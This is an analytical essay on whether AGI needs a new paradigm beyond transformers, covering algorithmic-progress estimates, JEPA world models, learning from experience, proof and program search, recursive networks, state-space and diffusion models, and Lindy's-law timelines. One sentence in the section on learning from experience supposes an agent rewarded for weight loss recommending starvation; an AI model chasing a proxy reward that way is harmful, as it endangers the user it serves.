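Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. The evolutions they list include much longer context, better working memory, continual learning, and training models to make good decisions in interactive environments. They expect some of these to be necessary for AGI, by which they mean roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. The examples they give include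 networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do, and pretraining with reinforcement learning.

They also report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm, without such additions, is insufficient for AGI. They count chains of thought, retrieval and tools as part of this paradigm, so the claim covers much more than plain text prediction. They don't cite a survey for this consensus. Even if they are right about it, it would be weak evidence that AGI needs a paradigm shift, because people who expect the current approach to succeed also expect it to improve.

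Their boundary between evolutions and paradigm shifts is hard to apply. They list Mamba, a state-space model without attention, among the evolutions, although it is a different architecture. They mention world models on both sides. They describe fixed weights as part of the current paradigm, yet they treat continual learning, which could mean that weights keep changing, as an evolution. Their evolutions all have a large community of researchers who work on them with leading models. By that standard, an idea could stop being a paradigm shift by becoming popular.

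Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come when the current approach hits a ceiling, but the history of aircraft suggests that engineers sometimes start sooner. The historian Edward Constant showed that jet engine pioneers began work while propeller planes were still getting faster. They knew from aerodynamics that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound. Constant called this a presumptive anomaly, a failure that theory predicts before anyone runs into it. The limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass could prompt a similar early search for alternatives in AI, although chains of thought already offer a way around them.

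### Four questions for any change

We can ask what a change replaces, rather than whether it is a paradigm shift. It might replace the training objective, the architecture, or the way the system learns after training. It might also change how performance grows with computation.

| Change | Training objective | Architecture | Learning after training | Growth with computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
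| Transformer (2017) | Same | New | Same | Changed: its advantage grows with scale |
| Reasoning training (2024) | Reward added to prediction | Same | Same | Changed: longer answers improve results |
| Agent harnesses | Same | Same network, new software around it | Saved notes, fixed weights | Unclear |
| Latent prediction | New | Partly new | Same | Unknown at the largest scale |

A new paradigm doesn't have to replace everything. The transformer is the clearest example the field has, and developers trained it with next-word prediction, which they were already using on older networks.

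Reasoning training kept the transformer and most of the pretraining, but it gave developers a second way to use computation to improve answers. This helps explain why some people call it a new paradigm and others call it an addition to the existing one. Harnesses can also have a large effect on performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. But comparing two harnesses doesn't show how performance would grow with ten times as much computation.

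Latent prediction, the approach LeCun favours, trains a system to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. It replaces the training objective, but many versions still use transformers. The weights also stay fixed after training unless another method updates them.

A reasonable rule is to call a change a paradigm shift if it replaces the objective, the architecture or the way of learning, and to use the fourth question to judge how much the change matters. Under this rule, reasoning training was an evolution with large effects. Latent prediction would be a paradigm shift even if it turned out to be useless. So would a model that kept adjusting its weights in use, although Genewein and colleagues would call that an evolution, and it would be equally hard to build under either label.

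### A few large changes or many small ones?

If most past progress came from many small improvements, the field could reasonably hope to reach AGI by adding more of them, but if it came from a few big changes, waiting for the next one would make more sense. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that most of these gains came from a few big changes.

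Better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by training small models and changing one component at a time. Most of the changes they tested reduced the computation needed by less than half. Because the improvements overlapped, all the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

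The picture changed when they compared models of different sizes. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. The LSTM fell further behind as the target rose, so the transformer's advantage depends on how much computation a developer has. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023 gave these gains:

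| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together, these gains multiply to about 3,400 times. Each share is the logarithm of a gain divided by the logarithm of the total, so a gain of 352 times counts as 72%. The two large changes account for 88% of the gain that the team could reconstruct. A further factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained.

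These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would greatly change the 352 figure. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding the best settings for large LSTMs, which may make the old design look worse than it was. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress from reasoning training.

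Better data is another possible explanation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by Patel and Han, compared several years of model improvements with improvements in training text. In 2019, a typical open dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were filtering text from the whole internet with programs trained to recognise useful pages. The data improvements appeared to matter more, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it can't show how much the switch from LSTMs helped. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes explain most of the measured gains.

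Headline rates of progress can hide these differences. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that all imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. It argues that their agreement is misleading because two are about training a model and one is about using it.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They estimate that this makes a transformer about twice as efficient at any size. If companies keep training larger models of this kind without inventing anything new, measured progress relative to an ordinary transformer is zero, because the efficiency gain stays at a factor of two. Relative to an LSTM, measured progress is about 63% a year.

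If the most valuable changes work best at large scale, they will be hard to recognise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a system's abilities only if developers have enough computation to use them. Gundlach and colleagues add that a new method could do worse than the old one in small experiments and better in large ones. A university laboratory that can run only small experiments might therefore test the transformer's successor and reject it. Supporters of any failed idea could use the same reasoning as an excuse, so they should at least show that the idea's disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

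### What each side means by "LLM"

In 2020 a large language model was a transformer that had learned to predict text. In 2026 people use the same name for a system that has also been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, writes long chains of thought, runs programs and searches the web. As a result, people who said large language models would be enough and people who said something new was needed can both claim that they were right.

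Altman used the broad meaning when he spoke at Stanford after an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided" and cited the result as proof that LLMs can discover new knowledge. He also said LLMs seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that require good judgement. The result is good evidence about the whole system, but it doesn't refute the claim that text prediction without reinforcement learning would never get that far.

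Critics benefit from the ambiguity too, because those who say that LLMs "alone" won't lead to AGI can treat every addition as a concession. In 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated his preference for hybrid systems, because they did better when they could run computer code. The code supplies exact, rule-based calculation, which he had long said neural networks need. But a pretrained transformer writes the code and controls when it runs, so the improvement also supports those who favored transformers.

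A claim about the limits of today's AI is easier to test if it specifies the components of the systems it covers. For example, the claim could be that no transformer with fixed weights will meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, whatever its training and tools. One such system that met the definition would disprove the claim, even if people disagreed about what "LLM" means.

### Altman's bet on a successor

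In February 2026, Altman told Stanford students that he expected someone to find another architecture "as big of a gain" as transformers had been over LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this to mean that AGI requires such a discovery. He contrasted the remark with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

Altman said he expects a large gain from something other than scale, but he didn't say that AGI depends on it. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told the same audience current second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. He also suggested that researchers use AI to look for the new architecture. His remarks are consistent with the view that today's approach will reach AGI and something better will follow.

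If effective computation grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 352-fold gain, based on Gundlach and colleagues' numbers, would equal roughly two and a half years of growth. By that measure, a successor would make AGI arrive sooner but wouldn't determine whether it is possible. It could matter more if it also removed a weakness that extra computation doesn't fix, such as the lack of lasting learning.

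Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, argues that the transformer's worst weaknesses are built into its mathematics. He cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that, in general, no method of calculating attention can avoid a steep rise in computation as texts get longer. The proof depends on an unproven conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a weaker conjecture. If one of these is correct, the stronger conjecture is also false, and the proof no longer supports its conclusion. Even if the proof stands, it shows only that transformers need a lot of computation to handle long texts, not that they can't reach AGI.

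*What General Intelligence Requires* lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, from links between words and the world to the ability to take part in institutions, and argues that no single new architecture could meet them all. Its main reason is that these requirements belong to different levels of description, such as computation and law, and that none can be reduced to another. However, one cause can meet several separate requirements. Pretraining improved translation, arithmetic and programming at once, although nobody would define any of these in terms of the others.

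In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, from Google, where he had co-led the development of Gemini. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that he would lead OpenAI's research on architecture. 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that he would both explore new architectures and continue to develop the transformer, though some commentators saw the move as the start of a search for the transformer's replacement. OpenAI evidently thinks better architectures are worth paying for, but a company would also want them if it believed the transformer could reach AGI at a higher cost.

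## Which alternatives are being built, and how far have they come?

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to build something other than a bigger language model. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that most of the start-ups looking beyond language models work on world models or reinforcement learning. Other teams are trying program search, tiny networks that go over a problem repeatedly, and replacements for attention. Nearly all of these systems are far smaller than the leading language models, and many of the test results come only from the systems' developers.

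### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

LeCun worked for years on networks that predict video pixel by pixel. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying he was "essentially failing the first 10 years". He gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. People can predict that it will fall but not exactly which way, let alone the colour of every pixel in the next frame. Training a network to get every pixel right therefore wastes effort on details that no one could predict.

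In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next frame. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, called its representation. A predictor estimates the next frame's representation from the current one and, often, an action. The encoder then processes the real next frame, and the training error is the distance between the predicted representation and the real one.

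Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree, and the encoder gives one number for the ball's position and one for the leaves. It encodes the current frame as (3, 7). The predictor predicts that the ball will move one unit and gives (4, 7), but the encoder gives (4, 2) for the next frame. The whole error comes from the leaves, which flutter at random. Training can remove this error by changing the encoder so that it no longer represents the leaves.

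The same pressure can go too far. An encoder that outputs (0, 0) for every frame makes prediction perfect and useless, because the error is zero and the representation contains nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent it with a second term in the training loss:

loss = ‖predicted − actual‖² + λ × (departure from a bell curve)

The second term penalizes the encoder if the representations of many frames don't spread out in a bell curve in every direction. A collapsed encoder puts them all at one point, so the penalty is large. The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.1 in the experiments. The model has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It planned up to 48 times as fast as world models built on large pretrained encoders and performed competitively with them, but the tests were simulations, such as pushing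 a block into place on a screen.

Ignoring what is unpredictable also has a drawback, because the direction the pen falls matters to someone who wants to catch it. If left is −1 and right is +1, and both are equally likely, the single guess with the lowest average squared error is 0, which would mean the pen stays upright. A predictor that gives only one answer can't represent both possibilities. A newer version predicts a range of possible futures, but according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), its developers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

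Some theory supports the approach. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites a proof that a JEPA with the bell-curve term can recover the true hidden variables of a system. The proof assumes that the system's rules stay the same and that randomness is simply added at each step. A gripper that slips more often when an object is wet would not meet the second condition. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the preprints that LeCun's circle published in May support the goal but are also evidence that current models are still brittle.

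### What a JEPA can do with a robot arm

The best-documented test on real machines comes from Meta, where LeCun worked until late 2025. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with about 1 billion weights on more than a million hours of video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict the representations of the hidden parts. To avoid collapse, they calculated the targets with a second encoder whose weights were a running average of the first one's. The method works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that little theory explains why.

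The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, together with the arms' movements. The robot receives a picture of the goal. The software samples 800 possible actions, predicts the representation each would lead to, and samples again around the actions whose predicted representations are closest to the goal's. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and plans again.

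Meta tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The team compared it with Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
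| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but Octo was a weak comparison, with only about 93 million weights. Meta's team also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which failed at every attempt to pick up an object and place it. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. For a full pick-and-place run of 18 steps, that adds up to over an hour of planning with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2.

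The robot also had help from the researchers, who tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and the software switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. Without those pictures, the system would have to plan much further ahead, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices per step, there are 1,000 plans of three steps and 10^18 plans of 18 steps.

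Assran and colleagues also report that errors accumulate when the model predicts from its own predictions. LeCun makes the same complaint about language models. His design limits this build-up by taking a new observation of the world after every action, and a programming agent does much the same when it runs its tests after each change.

It is unclear how much V-JEPA 2 would gain from more computation, because no one has published results for a JEPA trained with as much as leading language models use. Enlarging V-JEPA 2's encoder from 300 million weights to 1 billion raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.5 points, and more video, longer training and sharper images brought the total gain to 4 points. Both the encoder and the predictor are transformers, so V-JEPA 2 tests a new training objective on an existing kind of network.

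### Later models and AMI Labs

In early 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* described the results of these planners as promising but still limited. They have improved since. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a model that learns its representations, its predictions and a way of choosing actions together. On tasks involving contact with objects, it succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On long tasks, it raised the success rate from 10.9% to 46.2%, so it still failed more than half the time.

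*Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes another new design, H-JEPA, which uses several levels. The top level predicts far ahead in coarse steps, and each of its predictions becomes a goal for the level below. In the same way, someone planning a trip to Paris decides to take a train before deciding how to get to the station. If H-JEPA works well, the robot could produce its own intermediate goals instead of needing a person to supply them as pictures.

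LeCun and Michael Rabbat, who co-wrote the H-JEPA paper, both work at AMI Labs, the company LeCun set up after leaving Meta. In March 2026 it announced $1.03 billion in funding. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* said it had neither a product nor a research result of its own. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun said the project starts with fundamental research and would not release a product in three months. In September Rabbat told TechCrunch that the company was still researching and building. He gave no date for a product, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, which reported on the interview.

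LeCun's claims go well beyond these results. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), he said at Sciences Po in Paris that month that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and presented JEPA as a more complete one. He told Gamble that language models work well for programming and mathematics, where reasoning consists of manipulating symbols, but will never manage everyday planning. AMI Labs wants to sell models that run factories, engines and other physical systems. Gamble's article describes the company as a portfolio company of Zetta, an investment firm, so it is not a neutral account.

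Other developers build world models that do produce pictures. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a transformer that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes, and states that the model keeps improving with more computation. PAN 2, which an Abu Dhabi university released in November, predicts changes in an internal representation and turns the result into video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). LeCun considers the video step wasteful, but it guards against collapse, since a network can't rebuild a scene from a representation that contains no information about it. It also lets people see what the model predicts.

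### Learning from experience

In April 2025, David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton published the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act. An agent would learn over months or years instead of in separate short conversations. Its rewards would come from measured results. For example, a rating of a cake recipe is more informative after someone has baked and eaten the cake than after someone has only read the recipe.

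A user's goal rarely matches a single measurement. If someone asks to get fitter and the agent's reward is weight loss, the agent may recommend starvation. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines many signals, such as sleep, heart rate and exercise, into one reward, and adjusts the combination when the user is unhappy. Human judgement still plays a part, but only in adjusting the reward.

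The best evidence for the approach comes from games. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning from human games and from playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. But in these games, a computer could easily play millions of times, and the result was always clear.

Experience is harder to gather outside games. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving cars have travelled more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. The real miles alone are about 130,000 times the distance a learner driver covers in 50 hours at 30 miles an hour, so a system that learns from experience doesn't necessarily learn efficiently.

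Sutton's own plan for doing better is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches the door. An OaK agent would:

1. learn to earn reward and invent new features that describe its situation, such as whether a door is open;
2. pick the most useful features and set itself the task of bringing each one about;
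3. learn an option for each task, and a model of where that option leads and what it costs;
4. plan with these options, and discard the features and options that don't help.

Planning with options would reduce the number of plans a robot has to search. A robot that chooses among ten muscle-like commands 300 times has 10^300 possible plans, while one that chooses among ten options three times has 1,000. Javed says the field lacks this kind of planning, which uses concepts the system has discovered for itself.

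When Sutton presented OaK in 2025, it was a research plan with gaps. The first step needs deep networks that keep learning reliably for as long as the agent runs, and he acknowledged that researchers didn't yet have them. Parts of the design have worked on small problems, but no published system combines all the parts on a large one.

Silver left Google DeepMind to found the London company Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised $1.1 billion in spring 2026. It aims to build a system that learns from its own experience without human data. AlphaGo used some human data, and current reasoning models use much more because they start from pretraining on human text. The company had shown no results when it raised the money.

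### Searching for proofs and programs

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, combines a neural network with a program that checks proofs. It receives a mathematical statement in the proof language Lean. A transformer with about 3 billion weights suggests possible next steps and estimates which are promising. Lean carries out each step and returns either an error or the goals that remain to be proved. The search follows the most promising branches until no goals remain, and training then reinforces the steps that led to the finished proof.

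The checker lets the system learn from its own work without learning mistakes. To give the system enough practice, the team had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but the system could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, the system also generated many variations and trained on them for days before it solved the originals.

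AlphaProof's best-known result is from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the answers and gave them 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean, some solutions took up to three days, and AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

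A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level working in ordinary language, within the time limit and without a formal checker. Such a checker is more useful for confirming that a result is right, as with the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis, and for training on problems whose answers nobody knows.

François Chollet wants to use a similar combination for problems of every kind. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop, his partner in ARC Prize, announced Ndea, a company that works on program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs that fit a few examples. A program such as "keep the largest shape" works on grids of any size or colour, whereas a network may fail on grids unlike those it was trained on. Finding the right program is difficult because 100 basic operations can be combined into a trillion six-step programs. If a network could narrow the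 choice to the three most likely operations at each step, only 729 programs would be left.

This works only if the right operation is among the three, so the network must guess well on problems that are new to it. Ndea has said little publicly about how well its system performs, and the high scores on Chollet's own puzzles have come from language models.

### Are language models with tools already hybrids?

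Since the 1990s, Gary Marcus has argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols. In one experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. When he gave it 1111, it returned 1110. Even binary numbers end in 0, so training had set the network's weights for the last digit to produce 0. A person sees that the output equals the input, and a one-line program can apply that rule to every number.

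Large language models can now copy a number, but they still make errors of this kind on tasks longer than their training examples. They can also write the one-line program. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, distinguishes symbolic programs that call a network from networks that call a symbolic program. AlphaProof belongs to the first type, because its search procedure calls the network for suggestions. A language model that runs code or a prover belongs to the second.

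By that classification, today's leading systems are hybrids. They still fall short of what Marcus wants, because he also asks for explicit knowledge that a program can look up, check and update, and for models of people, objects and events. A code interpreter lets a model calculate exactly, but the model's knowledge is still spread across its weights.

In TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, the chief executive of Pathway, a start-up with a rival architecture, cites a test in which o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1 solved none of a set of very hard Sudokus. A model with tools can write and run a Sudoku solver, but she doesn't count this as reasoning because the model has handed the problem over instead of thinking it through.

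The test is out of date, since those models appeared in early 2025. The objection also sets a standard that few people meet. An engineer who writes a program to calculate the load on a bridge has understood the problem well enough to specify it, which is often the hard part. Her point about problems with vague rules is stronger. A doctor who weighs side effects against a patient's wishes can't turn the whole decision into a program, and there a model has to rely on its own judgement. But a prover or a rule-based component would help no more than a program would, so many hybrids have the same difficulty.

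### Tiny networks that think in loops

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights. Two small networks pass lists of numbers back and forth, one updating quickly and the other slowly, until the model produces an answer without having written out its reasoning. It then runs again from its current state to improve the answer, and can repeat this up to 16 times.

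Wang's team credited HRM's performance to its two processing speeds, which they compared to the brain. ARC Prize tested this explanation by changing parts of the system. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of HRM, so the hierarchy mattered little. Repeated refinement of the answer mattered much more, with the first round alone adding 13 percentage points.

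ARC Prize also found that most of the score came from training on the puzzles in the test. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pathway, explains how this works. Developers add the worked examples of each test puzzle to the training data, in many rotated and recoloured versions, and give each puzzle its own learned label. The test answers stay hidden, but the model can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

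Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one network with two layers and 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer and a separate scratchpad of numbers, updates the scratchpad several times, and then corrects the answer.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
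| HRM | 27 million | 32% | 2% | $1.48 | ARC Prize |
| TRM | 7 million | 40% | 6% | $1.76 | ARC Prize |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | Not reported | $0.0007 | Pathway and co-authors |

These scores are remarkable for models this small, and TRM beat several large language models of early 2025. But each of the two recursive models was trained for a single kind of puzzle, and neither can read a question or use what it learned from grids in any other task. Sapient has since reported good results with HRM-Text, a language model with 1 billion weights that uses the same idea. A language model is a more relevant test for general intelligence, though this one is still tiny by current standards.

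### Pathway's Dragon Hatchling

BDH-CQ, in the last row of the table, also reasons without words, but it can attempt a new puzzle without training on it. The model reads the worked examples one after another and updates a memory after each. It then works on the new grid by changing an internal workspace R times:

memory after example t = U(memory before it, example t)

workspace after round r + 1 = F(workspace after round r, memory)

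U and F are networks with fixed weights. Because the model doesn't have to turn each step into text, it can in principle keep several possible answers open at once. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive says that developers are in effect gluing chains of thought onto transformers, which she considers ill-suited to learning over time.

The company claims the best score for the price on ARC-AGI-1. It calculates a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds on a graphics processor that costs $3 an hour. By its calculation, the model is 11 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, which scored 34.2%. However, the paper also gives a cost of $0.0027 for a run with the same score, which would make the model only about three times cheaper. The researchers who audited the score were co-authors of the paper and did not have access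 to the model's weights.

Engdahl and colleagues report that the model could put up to five coloured bars in order of height almost every time, but got only 1 in 24 right with eight bars. It solved about half of the eight-bar tasks when one of the worked examples also had eight bars. On another set of 160 tasks with three test grids each, it got only some of the grids right in 52 tasks, which suggests that it often hadn't found the rule or didn't apply it consistently.

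Pathway keeps the exact design and training method secret, which makes its larger claims hard to check. The paper states that in early experiments with up to 600 billion weights, the design improved with scale in the same way transformers do, but it includes no data from those experiments. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduced the architecture, compared it with transformers similar to GPT-2, a model from 2019. The company also promotes its designs as a route to continual learning. BDH-CQ can remember a puzzle while solving it, but its weights don't change in use, and the experiments don't show any lasting learning.

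### State-space models and hybrids with attention

State-space models have come closer to everyday use. They keep a running summary of fixed size, so each new word takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. In the simplest case, the summary is one number, which the model halves before adding each new input. Inputs of 8, 0 and 0 give summaries of 8, 4 and 2, so older information fades. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, calculates from each input how much of the summary to keep and how much to overwrite.

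A state-space model's fixed-size summary can't hold everything in a long text. If the text lists 10,000 names with phone numbers and a question then asks for one of them, a transformer can look back at the right line, while a state-space model must already have stored every number to be sure of having the right one. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained a transformer and two kinds of Mamba on the same data, all with about 8 billion weights. The pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tests but did worse at copying text and looking things up.

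The team then built a hybrid in which only about 7% of the layers used attention. It scored 2.65 points higher than the transformer on average across 12 standard tests, and the team estimated that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. The developers of Olmo Hybrid, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights, similarly reported that it matched their comparable transformer's score on a broad knowledge test with about half as much training text.

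Nvidia and Alibaba have released models of this mixed kind, so companies are already using the idea. So far the gains are mainly in speed, memory and training cost. Like transformers, these models learn by next-token prediction and keep their weights fixed after training, and they have mostly the same formal limits. They therefore make the current approach more efficient without removing the weaknesses its critics complain about most.

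### Writing by diffusion

Diffusion language models can fill in the words of a text in any order, rather than from left to right. During training, a program hides some of the words in a text, and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with every position hidden, fills in the words it predicts with the most confidence, and keeps filling in more until the text is complete. For example, it might first produce "the ___ sat ___ the ___" and then add "cat", "on" and "mat".

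*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) explains that a diffusion model could help because it works on the whole answer at once. An ordinary model asked how many words its answer will contain has to write the number before the rest of the answer. But the paper also cites evidence that ordinary transformers plan ahead to some extent, because researchers could predict the next two or three tokens from a model's internal numbers before the model had written them.

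Diffusion is less efficient when computation is the limit. Shen Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion models needed about 16 times as much computation as ordinary ones to reach the same loss, though both improved at a similar rate as they grew. But when Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both kinds repeatedly on the same limited text in 2025, the diffusion models eventually performed better. An ordinary model always predicts the six words of "the cat sat on the mat" in the same order, while a diffusion model can train on any of the 63 ways to hide at least one of them. A diffusion model can therefore keep learning from a text after an ordinary model has begun to memorise it.

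That advantage could become valuable if human text runs short. For now, companies mainly advertise diffusion models' speed. Google and the start-up Inception have both shown diffusion models that write more than 1,000 tokens a second. No published diffusion model matches the best ordinary language models in reasoning, and most have only a few billion weights.

### Laboratories that disclose little

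Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, has raised about $3 billion without describing its method. Outsiders have little information beyond the rumour about a model whose weights change as it reads.

Jerry Tworek has been more open about his reasons, though not about his results. At OpenAI he was a leading believer in reinforcement learning, and in 2024 he thought it might produce AGI in 2025. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) that he, like Sutskever, came to think scores rose partly because the training tasks resembled the tests, while the models still struggled with vague and changing problems outside the laboratory. Each time a model failed at something new, people had to collect examples and retrain it, so Tworek concluded that the laboratory was doing the learning rather than the model.

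He then founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. They want to build learning into the architecture, so that a model can determine after release what to keep from its experience and how to change. Tworek doesn't think reinforcement learning can do all of this. People learn to kick a ball by trial and error, but they may learn mathematics by reading a definition, comparing it with what they know and understanding it without any reward.

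Anil adds that transformers do too little sequential computation before producing each word, and he regards long chains of thought as a patch for this. He also insists that a new design, however good in theory, must run efficiently on existing chips. The founders are willing to keep any parts of the transformer that work. As of August 2026, they had described in some detail the system they want, but had not presented a model or a test score.

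## If a new theory is needed, how much later would AGI come?

People who think AGI needs a new method often conclude that it must be decades away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed that conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He assumed for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asked how long the field might wait for an advance big enough to replace them. He estimated a 25% chance that such an advance would come within three to five years, which is about when believers in language models expect AGI.

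### Alexander's calculation

Alexander lists the main advances behind today's chatbots, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to chains of thought in 2024. The expected delay to AGI depends on how far back in this list a critic thinks the field went wrong. LeCun accepts deep learning but not language models, which implies that AGI would need an advance about as big as the transformer. For someone who also doubts deep learning, the advance would have to be bigger.

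To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that expects a situation to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If t years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance that the next one comes within s years is

P = s / (s + t)

The formula follows if today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between two advances. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. If we are, at least three quarters of it has passed, so the remaining wait is at most a third of the time since the last advance. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years.

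| Last advance of the size needed | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

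Alexander used only the two middle rows. The others apply his rule to other dates on his list.

If the rule is sound, a missing paradigm doesn't prove that AGI is far off. But if AGI needs an advance the size of the transformer, the same rule gives a 25% chance that the field will wait more than 27 years for it, as the last column shows.

### Testing the assumptions

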